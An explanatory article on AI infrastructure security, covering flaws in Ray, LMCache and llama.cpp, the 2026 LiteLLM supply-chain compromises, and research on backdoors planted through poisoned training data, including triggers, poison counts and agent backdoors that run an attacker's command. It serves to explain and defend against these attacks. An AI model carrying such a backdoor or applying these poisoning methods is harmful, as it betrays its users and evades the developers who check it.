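In November 2023, security researchers published five CVEs in Ray. Anyscale fixed all but CVE-2023-48022, the lack of a login for submitting jobs. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), the company argued that this was neither a vulnerability nor a bug, because Ray is meant to run whatever code its users send. In its view, the security boundary therefore lies outside the cluster, and operators must keep untrusted machines away. The company also feared that a login would give users false confidence and lead them to neglect network security, but it promised to add one later as an extra layer of defence.

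*CVE-2023-48022* is marked "Disputed" in the American government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). According to Oligo Security, many scanning tools ignore disputed entries, and Google's open-source vulnerability database did not include this one. A company that relied on such tools would have received no warning.

In March 2024, Oligo reported that attackers had been submitting their own jobs to Ray clusters through dashboards open to the internet, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. The earliest trace of the campaign dates from 5 September 2023, more than two months before the CVE appeared. Most of the clusters that Oligo identified were either running cryptocurrency miners, which use the clusters' expensive graphics chips to earn money for the attacker, or giving the attacker a remote command line.

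The clusters also held database passwords, keys to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack, Hugging Face and the payment company Stripe. A stolen Hugging Face token could let an attacker replace a company's published models and so reach everyone who downloads them. Oligo saw evidence that attackers had copied encrypted passwords, but for many of the other credentials it showed only that attackers could have accessed them.

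The size of the campaign is uncertain. Oligo described both thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) reported 315 affected hosts worldwide on 28 March 2024. These figures can be consistent, because one exposed host may control a cluster of many machines. Oligo's estimate of almost a billion dollars is for the value of the machines and computing power that might have been compromised, not the victims' losses.

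Anyscale described the affected clusters as misconfigured and released a tool that lets operators check whether outsiders can reach theirs. That description puts too much of the blame on users. Oligo pointed out that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters, encouraged them to make the dashboard listen on every network interface. That setting exposes a machine to the internet only if nothing else blocks outside traffic. BeyondMachines describes a later campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, that used the same disputed flaw to build a self-spreading network of mining machines.

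### The attack through a developer's browser

The next serious flaw in Ray, CVE-2025-62593, affected developers who had not exposed anything to the internet. Many developers run Ray on their own computers for testing, where other machines may be unable to reach it. But the developer's browser is on the same computer, and it runs code from the websites the developer visits.

Browsers normally prevent a page on one site from reading data from another, and they identify sites by name. In a DNS rebinding attack, the attacker owns a site's name and, after a visitor loads the page, changes the address behind that name to point to the visitor's own computer. The browser still treats it as the same site, so the page can send requests to programs on that computer, including Ray.

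Ray's developers had anticipated attacks from browsers, but their defence was weak. Ray rejected any request whose User-Agent header, which identifies the browser, began with "Mozilla", as most browsers' headers do. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) explains that web standards allow a page to change this header, and that the attack worked in Firefox and Safari. If a developer opened a malicious page or received a malicious advertisement, Ray's job service, which still had no login, would run the attacker's code.

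GitLab scores the flaw 9.6, higher than the 8.8 usually given to a flaw that needs a victim's help, because the attack crosses from one program into another. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* rates it one level lower, as "Important", because the developer has to visit the page. According to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026), attackers could also use it against Ray on other nearby machines on the network.

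Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw in November 2025. On 17 August 2026, CISA added it to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that American federal agencies had until 20 August to install the fix or stop using Ray. CISA did not describe the attacks, so it is unclear who the victims were or whether the attackers came in through browsers.

The short deadline reflects a June directive from CISA (2026) that tells agencies to repair the riskiest flaws first. According to CyberScoop, if a flaw meets all four of the directive's criteria, agencies must fix it within three days and check whether attackers have already got in. The directive does not bind private companies.

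This case weakens Anyscale's 2023 argument, which assumed that operators can keep untrusted parties outside the network boundary. A developer running Ray on a private laptop behind a firewall could still let a stranger's code inside that boundary by opening a web page. Anyscale was right, however, that someone with permission to submit jobs gains nothing from a bug that lets them run code, and that a login cannot make a badly exposed cluster safe.

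Version 2.52.0 also introduced the login that Anyscale had promised, a secret token that must accompany each request. A malicious page would not know the token, so this would have stopped the attack even without the improved browser check. In Ray's *Security*, the developers still insist that tokens supplement a controlled network and do not replace it. According to Ray's *Token Authentication*, the feature is off by default, so it protects only users who know about it and turn it on, but Anyscale plans to enable it by default in future releases.

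The official catalogue still reflects the maintainers' view. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that another CVE, this time against version 2.52.0 itself, was withdrawn because it was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model. A company that checks only for CVEs will therefore miss some services that are designed to run strangers' commands.

Web pages can reach other local services besides Ray. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes the same route to Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, when people use it on Windows with NVIDIA's NemoClaw. Ollama's interface required no login in that setup, and an attacker could have used it to plant lasting instructions in the model.

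### LMCache and llama.cpp's RPC server

LMCache saves the results of earlier calculations so that model servers such as vLLM do not have to process the same text again. It can run inside vLLM or as a separate server that several machines share. On 7 October 2026, the security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-105192, a vulnerability in the separate server with a severity score of 9.8.

According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), the LMCache server unpacks one kind of message with pickle before checking its type. Anyone who can connect to the server can therefore run commands on it by sending a single message. In the project's official container images, those commands run with full administrator rights.

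By default, the LMCache server accepts connections only from its own machine. Operators have to change that to share the cache, and the project's own Kubernetes example opens the server on every network interface, much as Ray's guide did for the dashboard. No fixed version existed when JFrog published its findings. JFrog advised operators to keep the server on the local machine or a trusted network, but a firewall only reduces the danger, since any machine it lets through can run code. Past attacks are also hard to detect, because JFrog's advisory doesn't explain how to check for them.

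A related flaw in vLLM, CVE-2026-105756, is much less serious. One malformed request could crash vLLM when it was connected to a separate LMCache server, but could not run code. The flaw scored 6.5, and vLLM's developers fixed it in version 0.30.0, released on 22 September.

The remote procedure call (RPC) server in llama.cpp lets one computer use the memory and processing power of others by running functions on them. The main program sends tensors over the network, along with commands to copy them or calculate with them. The RPC server has the same kinds of memory errors as the numerical code and, like the model servers, requires no login.

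NVD's *CVE-2026-34159* describes a flaw from April 2026 in a server that skipped every check on a tensor's position in memory if one field in the tensor's description was zero. Anyone who could connect to the server could read and write the program's memory. The server also revealed the addresses of its memory blocks, which defeated the protection of random memory placement, so the attacker could run code. Build b8492 fixed the flaw.

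The earlier fix left other fields of the tensor's description unchecked, and in August Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) recorded a second flaw in the same function. A third flaw, listed in Debian's *CVE-2026-86317*, lets an attacker make an internal check fail, which normally just stops the program. The project's issue tracker automatically closed the reports of the second and third flaws because nobody had responded to them, so a closed report does not prove that the flaw has been repaired.

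The most recent flaw, CVE-2026-137567, became public on 26 November 2026 and scores 9.3 for severity under version 4 of the scoring system. According to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), an attacker can ask the server to copy data into a tensor that is supposed to have no elements and whose address lies before the start of its memory block. The server then writes outside the block, which can crash the server or let the attacker run code. As with the flaw in April, the attacker needs only a connection to the server.

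Build b12658 fixes the problem. On the day of publication, the flaw was not on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities and public databases contained no working attack, but a check that early is weak evidence of whether attacks will follow.

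## Tampered packages and release systems

Operators usually fix a flaw in a model server by installing a newer version, but attackers may have tampered with that version before it reaches them. In 2026, attackers twice tampered with LiteLLM, a Python package that many AI applications use to send requests to models.

### From the source code to the user's machine

Developers usually keep a Python package's source code in a GitHub repository. Each saved version, or commit, has a fingerprint calculated from its contents. To publish a release, the maintainers attach a tag such as "v1.2" to a commit. A build system then fetches the code, tests it, scans it for known flaws and packs it into a file, which it may also sign. It uploads the file to a registry such as PyPI, using a token that authorizes it to publish under the package's name. The user's installer, usually pip, requests the package from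 the registry by name and downloads the newest version unless the user has specified another.

An attacker can interfere at each of these points. Someone with a maintainer's account can change the source code or move a tag to a different commit. A malicious tool in the build system can often read every password and token available to the build. PyPI describes such an attack on Ultralytics, an image-recognition package, in which attackers compromised the project's automated builds on GitHub and then its PyPI token. Someone who steals a publishing token can upload a file made elsewhere, without using the repository or the build system.

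The installer can also fetch the wrong package, as happened to users of PyTorch in December 2022. PyTorch's nightly version, a daily test release, needed a package called torchtriton, which the PyTorch team distributed from its own download site. Someone registered the same name on PyPI, and pip chose the PyPI copy. For about five days, people who installed the nightly version on Linux with pip received a program that copied files from their machines, including the SSH keys that developers use to log in to other computers. The attacker hadn't touched PyTorch's source code, build system or accounts. The team renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI. The stable releases were unaffected.

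### Why attackers want LiteLLM

LiteLLM can run as a gateway, a server through which a company's applications reach models from many providers. The parcel company might use one provider's model to answer customers and a cheaper one to sort their messages. The gateway forwards each request and records what each team spends. To do this, it stores the company's access keys for all its providers in one database. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) points out that a single compromised server therefore exposes all of those accounts. A thief can use the keys to run models at the company's expense.

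Some gateways are easy to enter without a tampered package. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the open internet and found that 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no login. A tampered package can also reach gateways behind a firewall, because their owners install it themselves.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts LiteLLM's installations at 15 to 20 million a week. Some people install it without choosing to, because agent frameworks such as CrewAI and DSPy can install it as a dependency, according to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

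### March 2026: the theft of a publishing token

The March attack began in Trivy, a scanner made by Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy before each release. In late February, an intruder exploited a badly configured build process in Trivy's repository and stole credentials. On 1 March, Aqua replaced the credentials it knew about, but it did not cancel all the old ones at the same time, and at least one kept working.

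On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. It also moved 76 of the 77 version tags on the GitHub component that runs the scanner, so even builds that specified an old version by its tag received the malicious code. The security company CloudSEK's reconstruction, *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026), explains that this code searched the build machine for secrets and then ran the normal scan. The build finished as usual, so its owners had no obvious reason to be suspicious.

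LiteLLM's build always installed the newest version of Trivy, and the scanner had access to the project's PyPI token. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the official advisory, attributes the malicious LiteLLM releases to a token exposed in this way. The evidence is good but incomplete. CloudSEK notes that nobody has published the build record or the PyPI login record that would connect the particular token to the uploads. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) concludes that the attackers bypassed the official release system by uploading the packages directly to PyPI, and that the source code on GitHub was clean.

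The attackers published LiteLLM version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Both collected cloud keys, SSH keys, database passwords and model-provider keys. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the affected part of the package. Version 1.82.8 added a file that ran whenever Python started, even for an unrelated program.

That addition exposed the attack because the startup file launched another copy of Python, which ran the same file and launched another, until the machine crashed. Engineers traced the problem on a machine where LiteLLM had been installed as a dependency of a plug-in for Cursor, a code editor.

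Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's developers say about 40 minutes, while PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. The longer time fits the download count better. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, all versions together would have been installed only about 68,000 times in 40 minutes. In 2 hours and 32 minutes, the total would have been about 258,000, and the malicious versions would account for 46% of it.

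### The estimate of 2,500 exposed organisations

In August, CloudSEK published a searchable list of more than 2,500 organisations whose secrets the March campaign may have exposed. According to The Hacker News (2026), the list is based on about 434,000 files that the attackers captured and CloudSEK obtained from confidential sources. CloudSEK matched the files to organisations using clues such as the build machine's identity and the developers' email domains. It ran two separate checks and withheld a match when they disagreed. A high-confidence match identifies whose systems a file came from, but it does not show that anyone used a stolen key. CloudSEK does not present the total as a count of victims.

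Most of this estimated exposure probably came from the attack on Trivy, not the one on LiteLLM. SOCRadar examined 2,188 of the records and found that 2,085 of them, or 95%, showed data collection before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM versions first appeared. The earliest record dates from 19 March, 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy release. The number of LiteLLM victims could be lower or higher than the remaining 103 organisations, because Trivy could account for some of them, and organisations that had already lost data through Trivy could have lost more through LiteLLM.

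The number of secrets per organisation is an even rougher guide. The list has 3,459 secrets for one organisation, all from six files. It has none for Volkswagen, although it links the company to 2,242 runs of its build systems.

Few organisations have confirmed harm. Mercor said the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it, according to The Hacker News. Attackers also used credentials stolen through Trivy to enter the GitHub repositories of the security company Checkmarx and publish malicious files. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the attack on Trivy led to the compromise of a European Commission cloud account and the theft of 91.7 GB of compressed data. Other cases may emerge, because a copied key works until its owner cancels it. The FBI warned in July that criminals were likely to use the stolen credentials long after the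 original attack.

### October 2026: a key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release system after March. Dholakia and Jaffer, who run the company, said that the system now stored fewer secrets and ran each stage of a build in a separate environment, so that one compromised tool could no longer read everything. The developers also began signing their Docker images, which package LiteLLM with everything it needs to run.

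The next attacker got in through a system outside the release process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the intrusion to 27 May, when a settings file appeared in one of LiteLLM's public repositories. The file contained the master key to the company's installation of an experimental platform for AI agents. Staff quickly noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key, so anyone who had copied it could still use it.

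The platform's agents needed a GitHub token to propose code changes on GitHub. A token with narrow permissions would have been enough, but the company had given the platform one from the account that owned its whole GitHub organisation. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took the owner's token, which gave them control of all the company's repositories. GitHub did not require a second proof of identity because it treats this kind of token as having already passed that check.

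The attacker then added build steps to internal repositories. These steps copied out any secrets they could access, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. With several identities, the attacker could propose a change under one name and approve it under another.

LiteLLM's official release system takes its instructions from a separate repository. The attacker proposed changing these instructions so that the system would fetch the source code from a malicious repository, but strict approval rules blocked the change. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the rules and made the change directly.

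A release normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this requirement to publish bug fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the requirement anyway. Relaxing it probably did make the attack harder to notice.

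The official system published the malicious version, 1.107.0, at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. PyPI stopped distributing it at 13:23. The Docker images remained available until 14:20 because staff had to wake the people with access to that registry. In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) found that the malicious code ran whenever Python started and that its targets included the provider keys in a gateway's database. The malicious code also installed a program that checked every hour for new code to run, so removing LiteLLM alone might not end the intrusion.

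Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials gave access to. The attack therefore had real victims, although no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

The number of victims could be much smaller than the 49,000 downloads. Many companies have a build system that reinstalls its packages every time a developer changes the code. If the parcel company's system did this thirty times during those two hours, it would add thirty downloads but only one victim. Security researchers and automatic scanners also download packages without running them, and some of the machines that do run them hold no useful secrets. There could also be more affected machines than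 downloads, because a company might download the package once, build it into an image and run that image on a hundred servers.

### What a signature proves

To sign a file, a build system calculates the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes, and uses a private key to compute a signature from it. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but creating one requires the private key. A valid signature therefore shows that the file has not changed since someone with the private key signed it.

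In October, that holder was LiteLLM's release system. LiteLLM's developers acknowledge in their follow-up report that the system "built, signed and published" the malicious version, as the project's incident page records. The signature correctly identified the system that produced the release, but it was no evidence that the source code was sound, because the attacker had changed where the system got its source.

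Comparing the package with the public source code would have revealed the problem. Singh found that the malicious files were not in LiteLLM's public repository and that the public tag for version 1.107.0 pointed to code labelled 1.108.0. Such comparisons also produce false alarms, since four other files differed from the public source in the same way as in LiteLLM's legitimate releases. They also cannot detect malicious code that an attacker adds to the public source itself.

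LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and switched to keyless signing in November. The build system now obtains a certificate that names the process it is running, so there is no permanent signing key to steal. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) gives instructions for checking that an image came from a particular process in LiteLLM's release repository. The October release would probably have passed this check too, because the attacker controlled that repository and used its official process.

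Signed records of origin, called attestations, would have been more useful in March, when the attackers bypassed the official release system. PyPI recommends attestations because they let users see when a release did not come through that system. They would have exposed the March uploads only if LiteLLM's earlier releases had carried them and users had checked for them.

### Pinned versions, delayed updates and short-lived keys

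Pinning a package means specifying the exact version to install. A lock file is stricter because it also records each file's hash, so the installer rejects a different file with the same version number. Either measure would have protected LiteLLM's users in both attacks, unless they changed the pinned version during those few hours. The official Docker image was also unaffected in March because of pinning. In October, the official images themselves were malicious, and operators who asked for the "latest" image received one unless they had pinned an older image.

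LiteLLM could have broken the March attack chain by pinning Trivy in its own build. Pinning to a commit hash is safest for tools fetched from GitHub, because anyone who controls a repository can move its tags, as TeamPCP did. Pinning would not have stopped the October attacker, who got in without a malicious tool.

Users can also wait before installing new releases. PyPI suggests a delay of, for example, three days. This would have protected users in both attacks, since PyPI removed each malicious release within three hours. But a delay can also hold back urgent repairs, such as the Ray fix that American agencies had to install within three days. Dependabot and Renovate, two popular update tools, exempt security updates from the delay by default. Waiting also works only if someone finds the malicious code in the meantime. In March, a programming mistake by the attackers made the code much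 easier to find, and less noticeable code might have gone undetected for more than three days.

Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with them. Under PyPI's trusted publisher system, a project stores no permanent publishing token. PyPI confirms which build process is making the request and issues a token that soon expires. This would probably have broken the March chain, because a token copied during a scan would have expired by the time the attackers tried to publish. However, malicious code inside the publishing step could still use a new token immediately.

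LiteLLM adopted trusted publishers after March, but they could not stop an attacker who ran the official release process. In October, the attacker used the master key, a long-lived credential. If it had expired after 30 days, it would have stopped working in June, more than three months earlier. A GitHub token that could only propose changes would have limited the damage even if the master key had still worked.

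Both attacks also depended on a leak that someone had noticed but not fully repaired. Aqua replaced its credentials but left an old one working, and an intruder who still has access may be able to read the replacements. After the October attack, LiteLLM removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it trusted, and began revoking every token in its internal systems and at its suppliers. Users who ran the malicious version also need to revoke their tokens, and to delete the malicious files before reinstalling a clean version.

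## Backdoors planted through training data

LiteLLM's users could reinstall clean software, but reinstalling doesn't remove a backdoor that a model has learned, because the backdoor is stored in weights the model also uses for ordinary tasks. An attacker who can change a model's code or weights directly can plant a backdoor without poisoning the training data. For anyone else, a small number of chosen training examples may be enough.

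### How poisoned examples become a backdoor

Training reduces a model's loss, the total of its errors on the training examples. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds poisoned examples to the data. Each one pairs an input that contains the trigger with the output the attacker wants. The developer's program then minimises the following sum, without knowing that it has two parts:

total loss = Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + Σ ℓ(*f*(*x′*), *t*)

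Here *f* is the model, and ℓ measures the error of a single output. The first sum covers the clean examples, with inputs *x* and correct answers *y*. The second covers the poisoned examples, where *x′* is an input with the trigger and *t* is the output the attacker wants.

Suppose the parcel company has 100,000 real chats, and its staff refused a refund in 5,000 of them. The dishonest contractor adds 300 chats in which the customer uses an odd phrase and the assistant approves a refund it should have refused. A model that ignores the phrase gets those 300 wrong, and a model that approves every refund gets 5,000 wrong. A model that approves improper refunds only when the phrase appears gets every chat right, so it has the lowest loss.

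The clean examples therefore help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that fine-tuning on a few poisoned examples alone sometimes doesn't plant the backdoor, while adding clean examples of the same task and format can make it reliable. With only the 300 poisoned chats, the parcel company's model could learn to approve refunds whether or not the phrase appears. The real refusals leave the phrase as the only difference between approved and refused chats. So an inspector who judges training examples one at a time can underestimate the danger.

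Researchers measure a backdoor with two numbers, and an attacker wants both to be high. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the attacker's output. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly.

A style of writing or the mention of a particular person can trigger a backdoor, as can a fixed phrase. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including some that respond to style or to mentions of a person. Poisoned examples made up 1% to 10% of the fine-tuning data, and the backdoors worked well with little loss of performance on clean tasks.

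Ordinary testing measures only clean accuracy, because developers test a model on examples that they set aside before training or collected in the same way, and these almost never contain the trigger. Guessing a long trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion ordered three-word sequences, and testing them all at a million per second would take about four years.

Testers who know the trigger can still miss a backdoor's effects if they check only final answers. In *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026) trained models whose reasoning becomes wrong before their answers do. The attack also requires access to the software that feeds requests to the model, so an attacker needs much more than the ability to poison data.

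### BadNets and the altered stop signs

Research on these backdoors largely began with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). In its scenario, a customer pays an outside firm to train a model, or downloads a finished one, and accepts it if it does well on the customer's own test images. The attacker controls the whole training process.

Their main experiment used a model that finds and classifies American traffic signs, with 8,612 images of stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The researchers tried three small stickers. For each one, they copied some of the images, digitally added the sticker to the sign, and labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

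| Model | Average accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the sticker classified as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Accuracy on speed-limit signs was 12 percentage points lower in the model with the bomb-sticker backdoor, but its average accuracy would still have satisfied most customers. A customer could have noticed the drop by comparing the model's accuracy on each type of sign with that of a clean model, though someone who outsources training usually doesn't have one.

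The backdoor also worked in at least one test outside the dataset. The researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Gu and colleagues then tested what happens when a customer retrains a backdoored model for a new task. They used clean images of Swedish signs, which fall into five classes instead of three. As was common practice, they retrained only the final layers and kept the earlier ones, which detect shapes and colours. The retrained model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger sticker. A Swedish model retrained from an American one without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the sticker alone explains only a small part of the drop.

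To strengthen the effect, the researchers found neurons in the American model that responded only to the trigger and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20. After retraining, accuracy on Swedish signs with the trigger was 45.1%, about 25 points lower than for the model without the backdoor. Accuracy on signs without the trigger also fell, to 68.3%. These neurons were in a layer that the retraining left unchanged, which probably helped the backdoor survive. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the customer retrained every layer.

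### Why 250 documents were enough

Gu and colleagues could add as many poisoned examples as they liked. They reported that, in an experiment with handwritten digits, the attack still worked when backdoored images made up only 10% of the training set. An outsider could hardly supply 10% of the training text for a large language model. These models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web.

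Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount of text, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight set-ups, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran every combination three times, which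 made 72 models.

The planted behaviour was harmless, as the model was only supposed to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the continuations' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

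The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size and amount of training data tested. With 250, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.007% of the smallest dataset and 0.00016% of the largest. The largest dataset is about 43 times the size of the smallest, so if the attack required a fixed share of the training data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest would need about 10,800 for the largest.

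The experiment cannot show that the number is exactly constant, because the researchers tested nothing between 100 and 250. The true requirement could have risen from just over 100 documents to 250 as the data grew 43-fold, and the results would look the same. In that case, the requirement would grow with roughly the fourth root of the amount of data, and poisoning a dataset 100 times larger than the largest one tested would take about 770 documents, which is still very few. The runs with 500 documents suggest slower growth than this, because models of all sizes learned the backdoor at about the same stage of training, after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents.

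Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of poisoned examples by clean text. Dilution seems weak anyway, since halving or doubling the clean text for a model of the same size made little difference.

They found the same pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training with between 0.1% and 5% poisoned data. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. When a single training step contained many of them, the model needed more in total, perhaps because it needs several weight updates to learn the behaviour.

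The fine-tuning experiments tested a more dangerous backdoor. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. The researchers fitted a formula to the results, in which the attack success rate is 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*), where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, the attack works half the time with about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The formula only summarises these runs, and other curves could fit them about as well.

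They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. They needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make it switch to German in more than 80% of triggered cases, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The size of the training steps mattered more. With a dataset of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers made the steps 16 times smaller. The 300 chats in the parcel company's case are more than any of these German-switching runs required.

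The order of the data also matters. In most runs, the researchers spread the poisoned examples evenly through the dataset. When they put them at the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning, training on enough clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate almost to zero.

### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Anthropic, which took part in the research, limits the pretraining result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Gibberish was convenient because the researchers could measure it during pretraining, but an attacker would usually want something more useful. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, is also small by current standards. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which poisoning scales differently under different conditions, so the pattern may not continue indefinitely as models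 grow.

Before releasing a pretrained language model, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and this can remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues imitated this stage by training models backdoored to switch languages to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the attack success rate below 30%, and for Pythia it fell almost to zero.

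*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for a backdoor that makes models answer harmful requests. Poisoning about 90 of the 4,500 examples of refusals (2%) made the backdoor work over 90% of the time. Later training on clean comparisons of better and worse replies deactivated it.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that a much more dangerous backdoor can survive later training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands. The trigger was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program.

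The largest model issued the command for 92.7% of triggered test requests after all three stages of clean training. The rate was 92.0% after the first stage, so the other two made almost no difference. Without the trigger, the models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did about as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests.

Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if any of them produced the command, so the 92.7% figure is not the success rate of a single attempt. If every request carried the same risk, a chance of about 8% per attempt would produce that figure. The measure makes sense for an agent with many users, since the attacker may need to succeed only once.

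The result also depended on the trigger and on how the attacker wrote the poison. The 92.7% rate was for a trigger that can occur naturally in the victim's file names. The rate was 10.5% for a rare string that the attacker must place where the agent will read it. Both rates came from poisoned documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose. With imitation chats instead, the rates fell to 3.2% and zero, respectively. Filters that look for suspicious chats would therefore miss the more effective kind of poison.

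These findings may be consistent with each other. Later training could remove a backdoor when the clean examples directly contradict the planted behaviour, as English answers to German questions do. Refusals of harmful requests likewise contradict a backdoor that makes a model answer them. Hu and colleagues' clean data, by contrast, had no particular connection to the planted command. Nobody has tested this explanation across the three set-ups, and some backdoors have survived even safety training.

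Hu and colleagues also used far more poison. Their 0.1% amounts to about 500,000 short documents, 2,000 times the 250 in the gibberish experiment. With the rare-string trigger, cutting the poison to 2,500 documents lowered the success rate from 20.0% to 1.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers didn't try such small amounts with the more effective trigger. The figure of 250 therefore applies only to gibberish in a freshly pretrained model, and there is no comparable estimate for taking control of a finished agent.

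The more effective trigger worked better on larger models. Its success rate was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest, although all three were trained on the same amount of text and poisoned data. Hu and colleagues expect the leading commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but the largest model they tested has only 4 billion parameters.

### Getting poisoned data in from outside

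In all these experiments, the researchers poisoned the training data themselves. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied whether an outsider could do this and found two ways.

The first way works on large image datasets that contain only captions and web addresses. Each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the maintainers made the list. By then, some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy one and put different images at the old addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000.

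Some attacks could succeed with far fewer images. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, in a private copy of the dataset and left the captions unchanged. They trained a model on this copy and tried to make it misclassify a chosen image, which worked in 60% of cases. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter label a chosen image as unsafe and succeeded in more than 90% of cases. Both are data poisoning attacks, but they target particular images rather than planting a backdoor with a reusable trigger.

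The researchers also bought expired domains from each dataset and recorded who requested the missing images. They returned only error messages, so they did no harm, but they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used the method and found only a domain reseller showing advertisements.

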